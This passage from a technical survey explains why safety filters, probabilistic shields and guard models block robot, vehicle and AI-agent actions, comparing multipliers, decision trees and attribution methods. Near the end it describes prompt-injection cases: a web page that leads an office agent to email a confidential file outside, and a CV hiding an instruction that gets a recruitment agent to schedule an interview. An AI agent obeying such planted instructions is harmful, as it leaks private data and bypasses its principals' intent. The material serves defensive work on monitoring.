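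Contributions still depend on how heavily the filter penalises changes to each part of the command, and many filters penalise some changes more than others. If changes to *y* count 1.5 times as much as changes to *x*, the filter still returns (1, 0.5), but the wall now accounts for 0.25 of the reduction in *x* instead of 0.5, and the shelf accounts for the other 0.75. A report of contributions should therefore include the weights.

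Some systems correct a command in two stages. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) studies a heating and cooling controller whose commands pass through a barrier filter and then a runtime guard, and it measures the two corrections separately. The total correction alone would not show whether the controller had learned anything about the barrier, because the controller can also reduce the total just by staying within the guard's limits.

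### Corrections and multipliers as explanations for people

The theory behind multipliers is old, but there is much less research on whether people can use them to understand a controller. The closest work comes from the process industries. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, examine controllers that compute the cheapest settings within a plant's operating limits. Their solutions also come with multipliers, known as shadow prices, although these controllers are not safety filters. Operators may switch a controller off if they can't get a satisfactory answer to questions such as why it is cutting the feed rate.

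Siang and O'Connor split each shadow price into contributions from the settings the controller can adjust, then rescale these to remove the units. An algorithm pairs each active limit with the setting mainly responsible for enforcing it. They applied this to 200 days of records from a controller with 30 adjustable settings and 63 monitored quantities. One setting was paired with the same limit 99.4% of the time. Engineers can use a history of these pairings to spot unusual ones.

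Siang and O'Connor describe the method as post hoc. The shadow prices are part of the controller's solution, but the controller never pairs settings with limits. The pairings can't be checked against an accepted right answer, and the researchers chose their rescaling method because it most consistently gave pairings that made engineering sense. This is evidence that the pairings are plausible, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful. They report no test of whether the method helped operators understand the controller better.

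Zhang and Tron instead let an operator feel the correction as a force on the hand. The robot still follows the operator's command, and the system uses the filter's command only to calculate the force. In the example of the wall and the shelf, the operator would feel a push in the direction (−1, −0.5), but could not tell that it came from two constraints, because the single constraint 2*x* + *y* ≤ 2.5 would produce the same push.

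Robots that observe each other have the same problem. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two robots carrying furniture when only one of them knows about an obstacle. The other robot infers the obstacle's position from its partner's correction. If a circular obstacle of known size is the only cause, the correction is enough to locate it. But if the partner is also correcting its distance from the other robot, there are more unknowns than equations, so the method has to favor a solution close to an initial estimate.

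Studies of people using these filters have mostly not examined whether users know which constraint changed a command. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a driving-simulator study with 83 participants and visual cues about interventions. Its hypotheses concern safety, comfort, satisfaction and the driver's sense of agency. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), some people operating a robot preferred no assistance and others preferred assistance with barrier constraints. The study measured workload, perceived control and perceived safety.

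### What the size of a multiplier means

A multiplier of zero normally means that the constraint did not affect this command, but it might if another constraint were removed. Suppose a pillar just behind the wall imposes the constraint *x* ≤ 1.1. Its multiplier is zero because the wall's limit is stricter, but if someone took down the wall, the pillar would limit the robot.

A positive, finite multiplier means that the constraint is active and holding the command away from the proposal. A large multiplier doesn't necessarily mean great danger. In Wang and colleagues' formula for a single constraint, the multiplier is the amount by which the proposed command violates the barrier condition, divided by the squared length of the constraint's direction vector. If the command has only a tenth of its usual effect on the barrier, the same violation requires a correction ten times as large and produces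 a multiplier a hundred times as large.

If the multiplier grows without limit, nothing the system can do will satisfy the constraint. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to train controllers by trial and error. Its constraint covers everything that happens from a given state onwards, not just one command. During training, the algorithm keeps raising a state's multiplier while the constraint is violated there. If some way of acting would satisfy the constraint, the multiplier can settle at a finite value, but otherwise it keeps growing. In one of the paper's examples, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared is travelling at 10 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 8 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent a collision.

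Ma and colleagues conclude that a multiplier of zero means the state is inside the region where safety is possible, a finite nonzero multiplier means it is on the edge, and an infinite one means it is outside. A neural network estimates the multiplier, and any value above a chosen threshold counts as infinite. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scheme to motorway driving. When such a system reports that safety was impossible, the report depends on the network's estimate, and rescaling the constraint could change which states exceed the threshold.

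### When no command is permitted

Suppose a forklift approaches the robot from behind, and a new constraint requires *x* ≥ 1.2 to stay ahead of it. The wall limits *x* to at most 1, so no command satisfies both constraints. By Farkas' lemma, if linear constraints conflict, they can always be multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added to give an impossible statement. Here, adding *x* ≤ 1 to −*x* ≤ −1.2 gives 0 ≤ −0.2. This proof uses the wall and forklift constraints but not the shelf constraint, so it identifies which constraints conflict, like an unsatisfiable core.

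In this case, the filter would have found no solution whatever command the planner had proposed, so "The proposed command was unsafe" would be a misleading explanation. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that whether a solution exists depends on the constraints and the actuator limits, not on the proposed command. For some linear systems, they can also distinguish conflicts that an engineer could remove by retuning the filter's gain from those that would remain whatever the gain.

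Sometimes a machine is not powerful enough to satisfy a safety constraint. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for this in filters with one safety constraint. The test calculates what would happen if every actuator went to its limit in the most helpful direction. If the constraint requires braking at 6 metres per second squared and the brakes can manage only 5, no command can satisfy it. General-purpose solvers can also fail for numerical reasons, and an engineer needs to know which kind of failure occurred, so the paper's procedure distinguishes verified commands, proven conflicts and cases that rounding errors leave undecided.

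Actuator limits can affect a correction even when a solution exists. Once one of an aircraft's control surfaces reaches its limit, the others have to supply the rest of the correction. A report has to include that limit to explain why the other surfaces moved so far.

Some systems allow a constraint to be broken, with a large penalty, so that they can still find a solution when no command satisfies every constraint. Fischer and colleagues' motion planner does this with its collision constraints. It may then be false to say that the system "changed the command to keep a safe distance", because the new command might not keep that distance either. A report should state by how much the new command breaks the constraint.

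### When the reason lies in the future

Predictive filters check whether a safe course of action would remain available after the proposed command. Wang and colleagues describe one for a car on a race track. It simulates the next five seconds of a recovery manoeuvre that slows the car almost to its minimum speed while steering it away from the edge of the track. The filter may change a command while the car is still well inside the track, because the recovery manoeuvre would no longer keep the car on the track after that command. Each moment of the simulated manoeuvre adds a constraint, so the multipliers can show which moment limited the command, such as when the car would reach a bend three seconds ahead.

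"The planned recovery would have left the track" explains this more accurately than "no safe recovery would have remained". The second explanation is an overstatement because the filter tested only one manoeuvre, and a different one might have worked.

Ordinary barrier filters use only the system's current state, so their behaviour over time can be hard to explain. Shangguan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* that these filters can leave a system safe but stuck. If a planner keeps steering a robot straight at a pillar, the filter may cancel the forward motion at every step without moving the robot sideways. A report on each step would correctly name the pillar, but none of the reports would explain why the robot had stood still for a minute.

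*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes a filter that also uses a learned estimate of how much correction the system will need in future. The filter can therefore change a command that breaks no barrier condition now. In that case, the barrier multipliers may all be zero, and the learned estimate is the reason for the change.

### Learned barriers

A hand-designed barrier can be wrong. On the race track, Wang and colleagues found that one standard method counted many unsafe states as safe, partly because it ignored the limits on how quickly the car could brake and turn. An engineer can find such an omission by reading the formula, but a neural network barrier has no readable formula.

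Researchers use learned barriers for constraints that are hard to write down, such as not spilling the contents of a bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that if a network is trained only to classify states as failures or not, its score gives little information about which commands are safer until the last moment. In one demonstration, a learned filter that switched to a fallback prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. A filter that makes minimal changes can still calculate multipliers from a learned barrier by using the slope of the network's score to find the constraint's direction. The contributions will still add up to the correction, but they don't show what in the camera image produced that slope.

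Some learned filters accept a constraint in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested whether one such filter followed the stated constraint or kept a robot arm away from everything. The filter treated the forbidden object differently from a harmless one, which suggests that the constraint affected its behaviour. If the filter stops the arm short of a forbidden vase, a report can name the instruction not to touch the vase as the constraint, but it still can't explain why the network judged that the arm was about to touch it.

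## What would have happened if the action had gone ahead?

A shield is built from a model of what each action is likely to lead to, and engineers can use the same model afterwards to show what a blocked action might have caused. This approach suits robots and vehicles whose surroundings an engineer can describe in detail. The rule that blocked the office email did not come from such a model, and nobody is likely to have one for that case. Someone could use a language model to forecast what the email would have caused, but that forecast would have played no part in the decision to block it.

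### From a model to a table of permitted actions

The model is usually a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything about the past that affects what happens next. Engineers also specify a safety property, for example that the car must not collide with anything within the next 30 steps.

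The calculation works backwards from failure. Unsafe states have a risk of 1, and all other states have a risk of 0 when no steps remain. For any other state *s* with *h* steps left:

```
risk(s, a, h)  =  sum over next states s′ of  P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)
risk(s, h)     =  the lowest risk(s, a, h) of any action a
```

Suppose an action leads to a state with a risk of 0.02 nine times out of ten, and otherwise to a state with a risk of 0.3. The action's risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048, so a shield with a threshold of 0.075 permits it. If the worse state were certain to end in failure, the action's risk would be 0.118 and the shield would block it.

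Some shields compare an action's risk with that of its alternatives instead of with a fixed threshold. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the action's risk by a number δ between 0 and 1, and permits the action if the result is no higher than the lowest risk available. With δ at 0.5, the shield blocks an action with a 2% risk if another action has a risk of 0.5%, but permits one with a 70% risk if the safest alternative has a risk of 40%. "The action was too risky" would be a poor explanation of the first decision, because the shield blocked the action for being much riskier than an alternative.

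The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a risk for every pair of state and action, but the finished shield gives the agent only a yes or no for each action. To find out why it permits one action and blocks another, a reader would have to compare rows of the shield's table, and one of the driving shields that Rieder and colleagues computed has 232,216 entries.

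### Two trees for the verdict

Rieder and colleagues replace the table with decision trees, which sort states by asking a series of simple questions about them. They first divide the states into four categories:

- In a safe state, every action has a risk at or below the threshold.
- In a critical state, some actions are at or below the threshold and others are above it.
- In a dangerous state, every action is above the threshold, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
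- In an unsafe state, the system has already broken the safety property.

"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. With a threshold of 0.075, a robot in a safe state may still have a 7.5% chance of an accident after its next move, even if it does everything right from then on.

Engineers compute a risk tree in advance, and it places each state in one of these categories. In the earlier example of a car 4 metres from an object, an operator might ask why the car may not keep its speed. The risk tree shows that the state is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. From this, the operator can tell that the shield has ruled out some actions, but not which ones.

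To see which actions are permitted, the operator needs an action tree. Each action tree covers the states in one critical or dangerous leaf of the risk tree, and its own leaves list the permitted actions. The 5-metre limit on keeping the car's speed comes from an action tree that permits only braking below that distance. In a dangerous state, the action tree gives the least risky action instead.

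*dtControl 2.0* (2021) describes the tool that learned these trees. The tool splits the states into groups until all the states in each group have the same label. The resulting tree reproduces the original controller exactly, whereas decision trees in machine learning usually tolerate some errors so that they can generalise to new cases. Finding the smallest such tree is computationally very hard, so the tool uses heuristics, and a shorter explanation may exist.

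The trees are post hoc, because the shield reached its verdict without them. The risk tree gives the right category for every state in the model, so Rudin's objection that imitations get some cases wrong mostly doesn't apply here. The operator can rely on the trees to predict how the verdict would change if the object were further away. However, a tree's explanation may be strange even if its verdict is always right.

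### An execution tree for the consequences

The operator may accept that the rule is 5 metres and still want to know what is wrong with keeping the same speed at 4 metres. Rieder and colleagues answer with an execution tree, which shows ways the blocked action could lead to harm. The prediction that the car would crash despite braking comes from this tree. One more step at the same speed would leave the car 2 metres from the object, in a dangerous state.

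To build the tree, the method assumes that the system takes the blocked action in the current state and the safest available action in every other state. The model then gives a probability for each path into an unsafe state. An algorithm lists these paths from most to least probable and stops once their combined probability exceeds the threshold. Paths that begin the same way share a branch.

In one experiment, a robot crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice and has a 5% chance of slipping in a different direction at each move. The shield's threshold was 0.075, and it blocked a move north from position (6, 7). The execution tree listed paths into holes with a combined probability of 0.08, which is enough to justify the block. The algorithm stopped counting there, so the full risk of the move may be higher than 0.08.

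With a threshold of zero, as in the paper's highway and aircraft experiments, a single path is enough. That path proves that harm was possible but doesn't show whether it was likely.

The paths also differ slightly from the calculation behind the verdict. If the robot slips and returns to its starting state, it repeats the blocked move in the execution tree, whereas the shield's calculation was based on it taking the safest action there. Such paths may rarely appear because they are longer and usually less probable, but any that do aren't good evidence for the block.

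Researchers who debug probabilistic models have used similar lists of paths for years. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) defines the most indicative counterexample as the smallest set of paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. If several sets are equally small, it is one with the highest total. Listing paths from most to least probable until their total exceeds the limit produces such a set. Even the smallest set can be large. If no path has a probability above 0.001, a limit of 0.075 requires at least 75 paths.

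Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, say that large sets of paths are of limited use to someone debugging by hand. Their method instead finds the smallest set of commands in the model's source code that together produce the violation. This would probably be more useful to an engineer who suspects the model is wrong than to an operator who wants to know what the car might have hit.

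### How much smaller are the trees?

Rieder and colleagues measured a tree's size by its number of nodes, counting both questions and final answers. They tested four versions of a highway simulation, in which the car had to stay 20 metres from other vehicles, and two of TaxiNet, in which an aircraft had to stay close to the centreline while taxiing.

| Setting | Table entries | One tree for the whole shield | Risk tree | Action tree, on average |
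|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| TaxiNet, normal ground | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| TaxiNet, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The largest reduction was in the highway version with three lanes and variable speed, where trees of 57 and about 45 nodes replaced a table of 232,216 entries. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for these trees, just under 70 and 36 nodes, but either pair is far smaller than the table.

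Much of the reduction comes from using a tree at all, and splitting it in two doesn't always help. On the simplest highway, a single tree for the whole shield had 7 nodes, while the risk and action trees had 10 between them (7 and 3). The two trees together were also slightly larger than the single tree on the three-lane highway with fixed speed and on slippery ground. Individual trees can also be much larger than the average. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one action tree had 81 nodes, so an operator who needed it would have saved little effort.

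For the frozen lake, the researchers generated ten random maps of each size, up to 50 by 50 squares. When holes covered about 15% of the map, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the tables. The trees stayed small even on large maps when holes covered about 4%, but grew when holes covered 20%. Critical states are harder to separate from dangerous ones when more holes are close together.

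Node counts are a doubtful measure of how easy an explanation is to understand, because someone asking about a single block reads only one path through each tree. If the trees were perfectly balanced, that person would read about eight questions in the 555-node tree, or nine or ten in total across the 57-node and 45-node trees. Real trees are rarely balanced, though, and learning the risk category first may help. The paper doesn't report path lengths, and it leaves a user study to future work.

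### Questions that people have to supply

The trees are small partly because Rieder and colleagues supplied useful tests for them. By default, the method compares individual features of the state, such as a coordinate, with fixed numbers. For the frozen lake, the researchers added the distance to the nearest hole, both overall and in each direction. For the largest highway model, they added a test of whether the car had room to brake. They report that another test, written for a few special cases, would have made that model's risk tree much smaller, but writing it takes detailed knowledge of the problem. They hope to automate the writing of such tests.

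These questions can be misleading even when the verdict is right. One is whether the car is "next to" another vehicle, but this is defined as whether the other vehicle will be inside the 20-metre safety zone at the next step. A vehicle that is still more than 20 metres ahead can therefore count as "next to" the car. As with FORGE's `UserConfirmed`, the reader needs the definition as well as the name.

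In the simplest highway, one question is about the distance to the vehicle ahead in the car's own lane, and the answer is set to 100 if there isn't one. The only other vehicle is in the right lane, so a large distance usually means that the car is in the left lane. The action tree for critical states uses this distance to decide whether the car may move right. Read literally, the tree forbids moving right because the car's own lane is clear, but the real reason is the vehicle in the right lane.

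An auditor could also mistake the cut-offs in a tree for official limits. TaxiNet's risk tree on normal ground separates heading errors above and below 12 degrees. The aircraft steers in steps of 5 degrees, so the tree only separates errors of 10 degrees from errors of 15, and a cut-off of 11 or 14 would work equally well. On slippery ground, where a turn has a 10% chance of being 5 degrees too large, the cut-off is 7.

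### When the model or the threshold misleads

An explanation drawn from the model is only as accurate as the model. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield's threshold was zero, so according to the model the car should never have crashed. It still crashed a few times during training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the model. The trees would not have revealed those inaccuracies, since they came from the same model.

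Some of these inaccuracies are deliberate simplifications. Jansen and colleagues estimated how other agents move by counting what they did when the controlled agent was in a broad zone, such as near or far. An execution tree built from such counts might include a precise probability that another robot turns into the corridor, even though the estimate ignores the controlled robot's exact position.

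The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts continuously to new data, so an engineer who rebuilds the explanation a week later could get a different answer. The engineer needs the model as it was when the shield blocked the action.

Even with a perfect model, a threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a shortcut has a 5% chance of an immediate accident and otherwise leaves the robot completely safe. A shield with a threshold of 0.075 permits the shortcut every time, but a robot that takes it ten times has a 40% chance of an accident. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in a power-management test. A shield that evaluated actions one at a time allowed everything a reward-seeking agent chose, and the agent had a 47.9% chance of reaching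 a bad state when the limit was 1%.

Heck and colleagues therefore designed shields that limit the total risk, but the decisions of these shields can be harder to explain. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter room A or room B. In each room it can take a safe action or one that is certain to cause an accident, and the total risk may not exceed 50%. The shield can permit the harmful action in only one room, so if it permits it in room A, it has to block it in room B. An execution tree for the blocked action in room B would correctly show an accident, but so would a tree for the permitted action in room A. The full reason for the block includes the fact that the shield would have allowed the harmful action in room A, which the robot never entered.

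The choice between the rooms may depend on the order of a log. One of the paper's methods starts with a strict shield and goes through recorded choices one by one, permitting each if the total risk stays within the limit. The method may block a choice late in the log only because an earlier one used up the allowed risk.

### What would the agent have done next?

The execution tree shows what could have followed the blocked action if the system had then behaved as safely as possible. The shield used the same assumption when it blocked the action. This assumption strengthens the case for the block, because even the best recovery would have been too risky. The tree doesn't show what the agent would actually have done. An agent that tried to maintain its speed at a distance of 4 metres might not have braked at 2 metres.

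In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk if the agent carries on with its own behaviour. They train a neural network to predict future safety violations, group similar states, and draw a graph of how the agent moves between the groups, with the average predicted risk for each group. The method needs no MDP written in advance, and unlike Rieder and colleagues, they tested their explanations on people.

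The disadvantage is that the graph is inaccurate. Across five agents, the normalised error in the displayed risk ranged from 33% to 63%, and the graph predicted the agent's actions correctly between 32% and 63% of the time. In some versions, the same network also triggers a shield that replaces risky actions, so its estimate decides whether the shield intervenes. But the shield uses the estimate for the exact state, while the graph shows an average for the group of states, so the displayed risk could be below the threshold even though the shield intervened.

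### A forecast and a fact about one occasion

After an intervention, people often want to know whether the accident would have happened. An MDP usually isn't enough to answer this, even if all its probabilities are correct. Suppose a move north had an 8% chance of ending in a hole, so the shield sent the robot east instead, where it had a 5% chance of slipping. The robot slipped but didn't fall in. These probabilities aren't enough to determine whether it would have fallen if it had gone north.

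If slips in the two directions are unrelated, the probability that the robot would have fallen into the hole going north is still 8%. If a gust of wind caused the slip, and any gust strong enough to do so would also have pushed a robot going north into the hole, the probability is 100%. If the wind that makes a robot slip going east would keep one going north out of the hole, the probability is zero. All three accounts fit the same MDP, because it gives the probabilities for each action separately, not how their outcomes are related.

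*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the range of counterfactual probabilities that fit a given MDP and observation. In a small example, the MDP and observation alone allowed the probability of one outcome under a different state and action to be anything from 0 to 1. A popular method that assumes one particular causal model gave 0.65. Lally and colleagues added two assumptions, including that seeing an outcome happen can't make it less likely in the alternative case, and the range narrowed to exactly 0.6.

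The probabilities may also be uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to models estimated from limited data. In one example, a different dose would have prevented a sepsis patient's bad outcome according to the best estimate, but not according to other models that the data also support.

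A shield doesn't need to resolve any of this to decide whether to block an action, because it uses only the forecast. "Moving north carried at least an 8% risk, even with the safest moves afterwards" can therefore be a faithful explanation of the block, while "the robot would have fallen" goes beyond what the shield calculated. The car is an easier case because its model is deterministic. If that model is right, keeping the car's speed unchanged would have caused a collision.

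## Which inputs made the action look risky?

Unlike a shield, a guard model can evaluate the office agent's email without a model of the consequences of sending it. Many guard models combine all their inputs about an action into a risk score and block the action if the score exceeds a threshold. A risk-contributor report divides that score among the inputs, such as the customer file and the outside address. Engineers can choose from several ways to divide the score, which can give very different results for the same email.

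### One email and two possible guards

Suppose the guard gives the blocked email a score of 0.90, above its threshold of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, only two inputs vary: whether the attached file is confidential and whether the recipient is outside the company. An engineer runs the guard on all four combinations. The table shows two possible sets of scores.

| Version of the email | Case A | Case B |
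|---|---|---|
| Public file to a colleague | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Confidential file to a colleague | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Public file to an outside recipient | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Confidential file to an outside recipient | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In case A, the guard reacts mainly to the combination of inputs, like the written rule that applied only when all its conditions held. In case B, either input alone is enough to trigger the guard, as when two separate rules each blocked the email.

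### Removing one input at a time

The simplest method takes away one input and records how far the score falls. If *r* is the guard's score and *x* is the full set of inputs, then

```
removal(i)  =  r(x) − r(x without i)
```

An email needs a recipient, so the engineer can't delete the recipient and has to substitute another value, called the baseline. Here the baseline is a colleague's address and a public file.

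Removal gives each input a value of 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 in case A and 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 in case B. These values correctly predict the effect of changing one input. In case A, changing either input brings the score down to 0.15 and lifts the block, but in case B neither change has any effect.

A reader could easily conclude from the second result that neither input mattered, although changing both would lower the score to 0.05. The usual test for a cause failed in the same way when two rules blocked the email. The numbers also aren't shares of the score, because in case A they add up to 1.50, while the score rises only 0.85 from the baseline.

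### Shapley values

Shapley values do add up. The method starts from the baseline, puts the real inputs back one at a time, and credits each input with the change in the score when it goes in. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. For *n* inputs, this gives

```
φ(i)  =  sum over sets S without i of
         |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ r(S and i) − r(S) ]
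```

where *r*(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

With two inputs there are only two orders. In case A, the file adds 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 if it goes in first and 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is 0.425. In case B, it adds 0.85 if it goes in first and nothing if it goes in second, which also averages 0.425. The address also has a Shapley value of 0.425 in both cases.

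The two shares add up to 0.85, the difference between the email's score and the baseline score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness. It makes the shares easy to present, but a reader who sees 0.425 for the file and 0.425 for the address cannot tell case A from case B. Dividing the verdict instead of the score doesn't help, because if a block counts as 1 and a pass as 0, each input gets 0.5 in both cases.

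Shapley values also take more computation than removal. Removal needs one extra run of the guard for each input, but exact Shapley values need a run for every possible set of inputs. The number of sets doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs have more than a million. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, usually estimates them from a sample of these sets.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the score changes as one input changes very slightly:

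```
gradient(i)  =  ∂r/∂xᵢ  at x
```

This calculation needs no baseline and is fast, but it requires access to the guard's internals and inputs in the form of numbers. Suppose the guard represents confidentiality as a number *c* and "outside the company" as a number *o*, both from 0 to 1. The simplest formulas that fit the table are

```
case A:   r = 0.05 + 0.10c + 0.10o + 0.65co
case B:   r = 0.05 + 0.85c + 0.85o − 0.85co
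```

For the blocked email, *c* and *o* are both 1, so the gradient for *c* is 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75 in case A and 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 in case B. These gradients match the removal results because the score is linear in *c* when *o* is fixed. Most guard models are nonlinear, so a score close to 1 may barely change when an input changes slightly, even if a larger change would bring it below the threshold.

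Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *b* to the real inputs:

```
IG(i)  =  (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂r/∂xᵢ at b + t(x − b),
          as t goes from 0 to 1
```

In case A, the gradient for *c* along the path is 0.10 + 0.65*t*, which averages 0.425. In case B it is 0.85 − 0.85*t*, which also averages 0.425. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients satisfy completeness, and here they also do not distinguish the two cases.

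### The baseline changes the shares

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of attribution method. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP takes its baseline from the training data, while integrated gradients usually uses a single example, such as an all-black image.

Suppose the engineer in case A replaces the harmless baseline email with the company's ordinary emails. None of these has a confidential file, and half go to outside recipients. The average baseline score is now 0.10. Adding only the confidential file raises the average to 0.525, and adding only the outside address raises it to 0.15. The file's Shapley value becomes 0.5875 and the address's becomes 0.2125. The guard, the email and the verdict haven't changed, but the file now gets nearly three times as much credit as the address.

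Both baselines are valid. The shares explain why this email scored higher than a harmless one if we use the first baseline, or higher than a typical one if we use the second, and an outside address is fairly typical at this company.

### What to report besides the shares

The employee can't work out from the shares alone how to get the email past the guard. A ranked list of factors, like the reason codes that accompany credit scores, would look the same in cases A and B. A useful report also gives the threshold, the baseline and the score after each single change. If no single change would lift the block, it gives the smallest combination of changes that would.

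In case A, the report could read: "This email scored 0.90, and the limit is 0.50. Sending a public file, or sending this file to a colleague, would have scored 0.15." In case B, it could read: "Changing only the file or only the recipient would still have scored 0.90. Changing both would have scored 0.05." The engineer can write either report from the four scores in the table without calculating any shares.

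The score after a change is more useful than the size of the drop. Even a drop of 0.30 would leave this email at 0.60, still above the threshold.

### Sharing out a controller's correction

We can use the same arithmetic to divide the correction in the earlier robot example between the wall to the east and the shelf in the corner. The wall alone would have forced a correction with a cost of 0.5, and the shelf alone one with a cost of 0.5625. Together they forced a correction with a cost of 0.625.

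The wall constraint adds 0.5 if it goes in first and 0.0625 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is the average, about 0.281. The shelf constraint adds 0.5625 if first and 0.125 if second, which averages about 0.344. The two values add up to 0.625. Dropping one constraint at a time accounted for only 0.1875 of that total, and Shapley values split the remaining 0.4375 equally between the two constraints.

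The baseline causes less trouble here, because a filter without constraints would leave the command unchanged, at zero cost. However, the shares understate the difference between the two constraints for someone considering removing one. The shelf's share is only about 1.2 times the wall's, although removing the shelf lowers the cost by twice as much as removing the wall.

### Labels for the source, the failure and the harm

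Employees and auditors may prefer a description of the danger to a list of numbers. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of small guard models that check the record of an agent's whole session for unsafe actions. For an unsafe session, the models can also label the risk source (where the danger entered), the failure mode (how the agent went wrong) and the real-world harm (what damage follows).

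For the office email, the risk source would be an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions came from a web page. The harm would be to privacy and confidentiality. The failure mode is harder to choose because the agent took an unauthorised action, trusted a web page without checking it and disclosed private information, and the scheme has a category for each.

The benchmark, ATBench, accepts only one primary label of each type, which may partly explain why the models do worst on failure modes. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. Results in the first two rows are from 250 unsafe sessions, and the others are from a newer version of the benchmark described in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026).

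| Model and benchmark | Risk source | Failure mode | Real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, first benchmark | 82.0 | 32.4 | 58.4 |
| Best general-purpose model for each label, first benchmark | 41.6 | 22.4 | 38.0 |
| AgentDoG, newer benchmark | 46.8 | 16.5 | 40.6 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, newer benchmark | 75.2 | 27.5 | 62.9 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, one model for verdict and labels, newer benchmark | 24.1 | 9.5 | 28.4 |

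Even the best of these models gets the failure mode wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The 82.0% for risk source also calls for some caution, because a program generated the first benchmark's sessions using the same procedure that produced AgentDoG's training data, though with different tools. Four language models voted on the labels, and people checked every session where the models disagreed about safety, plus a sample of the rest. On the newer benchmark, the first AgentDoG identified the risk source correctly less than half the time.

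The most accurate labels are also post hoc. In both versions of AgentDoG, one model gives the verdict and a separately trained model gives the labels. The last row of the table is for an experimental model that does both jobs. Its verdicts were correct 78.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the standard model of the same size, but its labels were much worse. The developers had not tuned it for labelling, so a later version might do better. For now, a correct label can describe the danger in a session without being the reason for the guard's verdict.

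### Why the agent chose the action

AgentDoG can also score the steps and sentences in a session, using a method from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*. The method replays the session one step at a time. After each step, it measures how likely a language model is to produce the action *a* that the agent eventually took. A step's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability:

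```
gain(i)  =  log p(a | steps 1 to i) − log p(a | steps 1 to i−1)
```

If the probability of the email was 1 in 1,000 before the office agent read the web page and 1 in 2 afterwards, the page's score is log 500, or about 6.2. This resembles a Shapley calculation that uses only the order in which things happened.

Within the steps that score highest, the method examines each sentence *s* in two ways:

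```
drop(s)   =  log p(a | steps 1 to i) − log p(a | steps 1 to i, without s)
hold(s)   =  log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | steps 1 to i)
score(s)  =  drop(s) + hold(s)
```

"Drop" removes the sentence to test whether the action needed it. "Hold" keeps only that sentence to test whether it would have been enough by itself. Adding the two cancels out the probability given the full context, so the score compares how likely the action is with only that sentence and how likely it is with everything except that sentence. If the web page repeated its malicious instruction word for word, each copy might score close to zero because the other copy would still be there.

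Liu and colleagues give an example in which an applicant hid an instruction in a CV, telling the recruitment agent that the record had already passed validation. The agent scheduled an interview. The hidden instruction received the highest scores, well above those for the applicant's ordinary details.

These scores explain why the agent chose the action, not why a guard would block it. For example, a "confidential" stamp on the customer file would probably make a careful agent less likely to send the file, so the stamp would get a negative score, even though it is one of the main reasons for a guard to block the email. To explain a guard's verdict, an engineer could replace the logarithm of the action's probability with the guard's risk score. Qian and colleagues suggest a similar method for future work, using a model that judges whether an action is appropriate.

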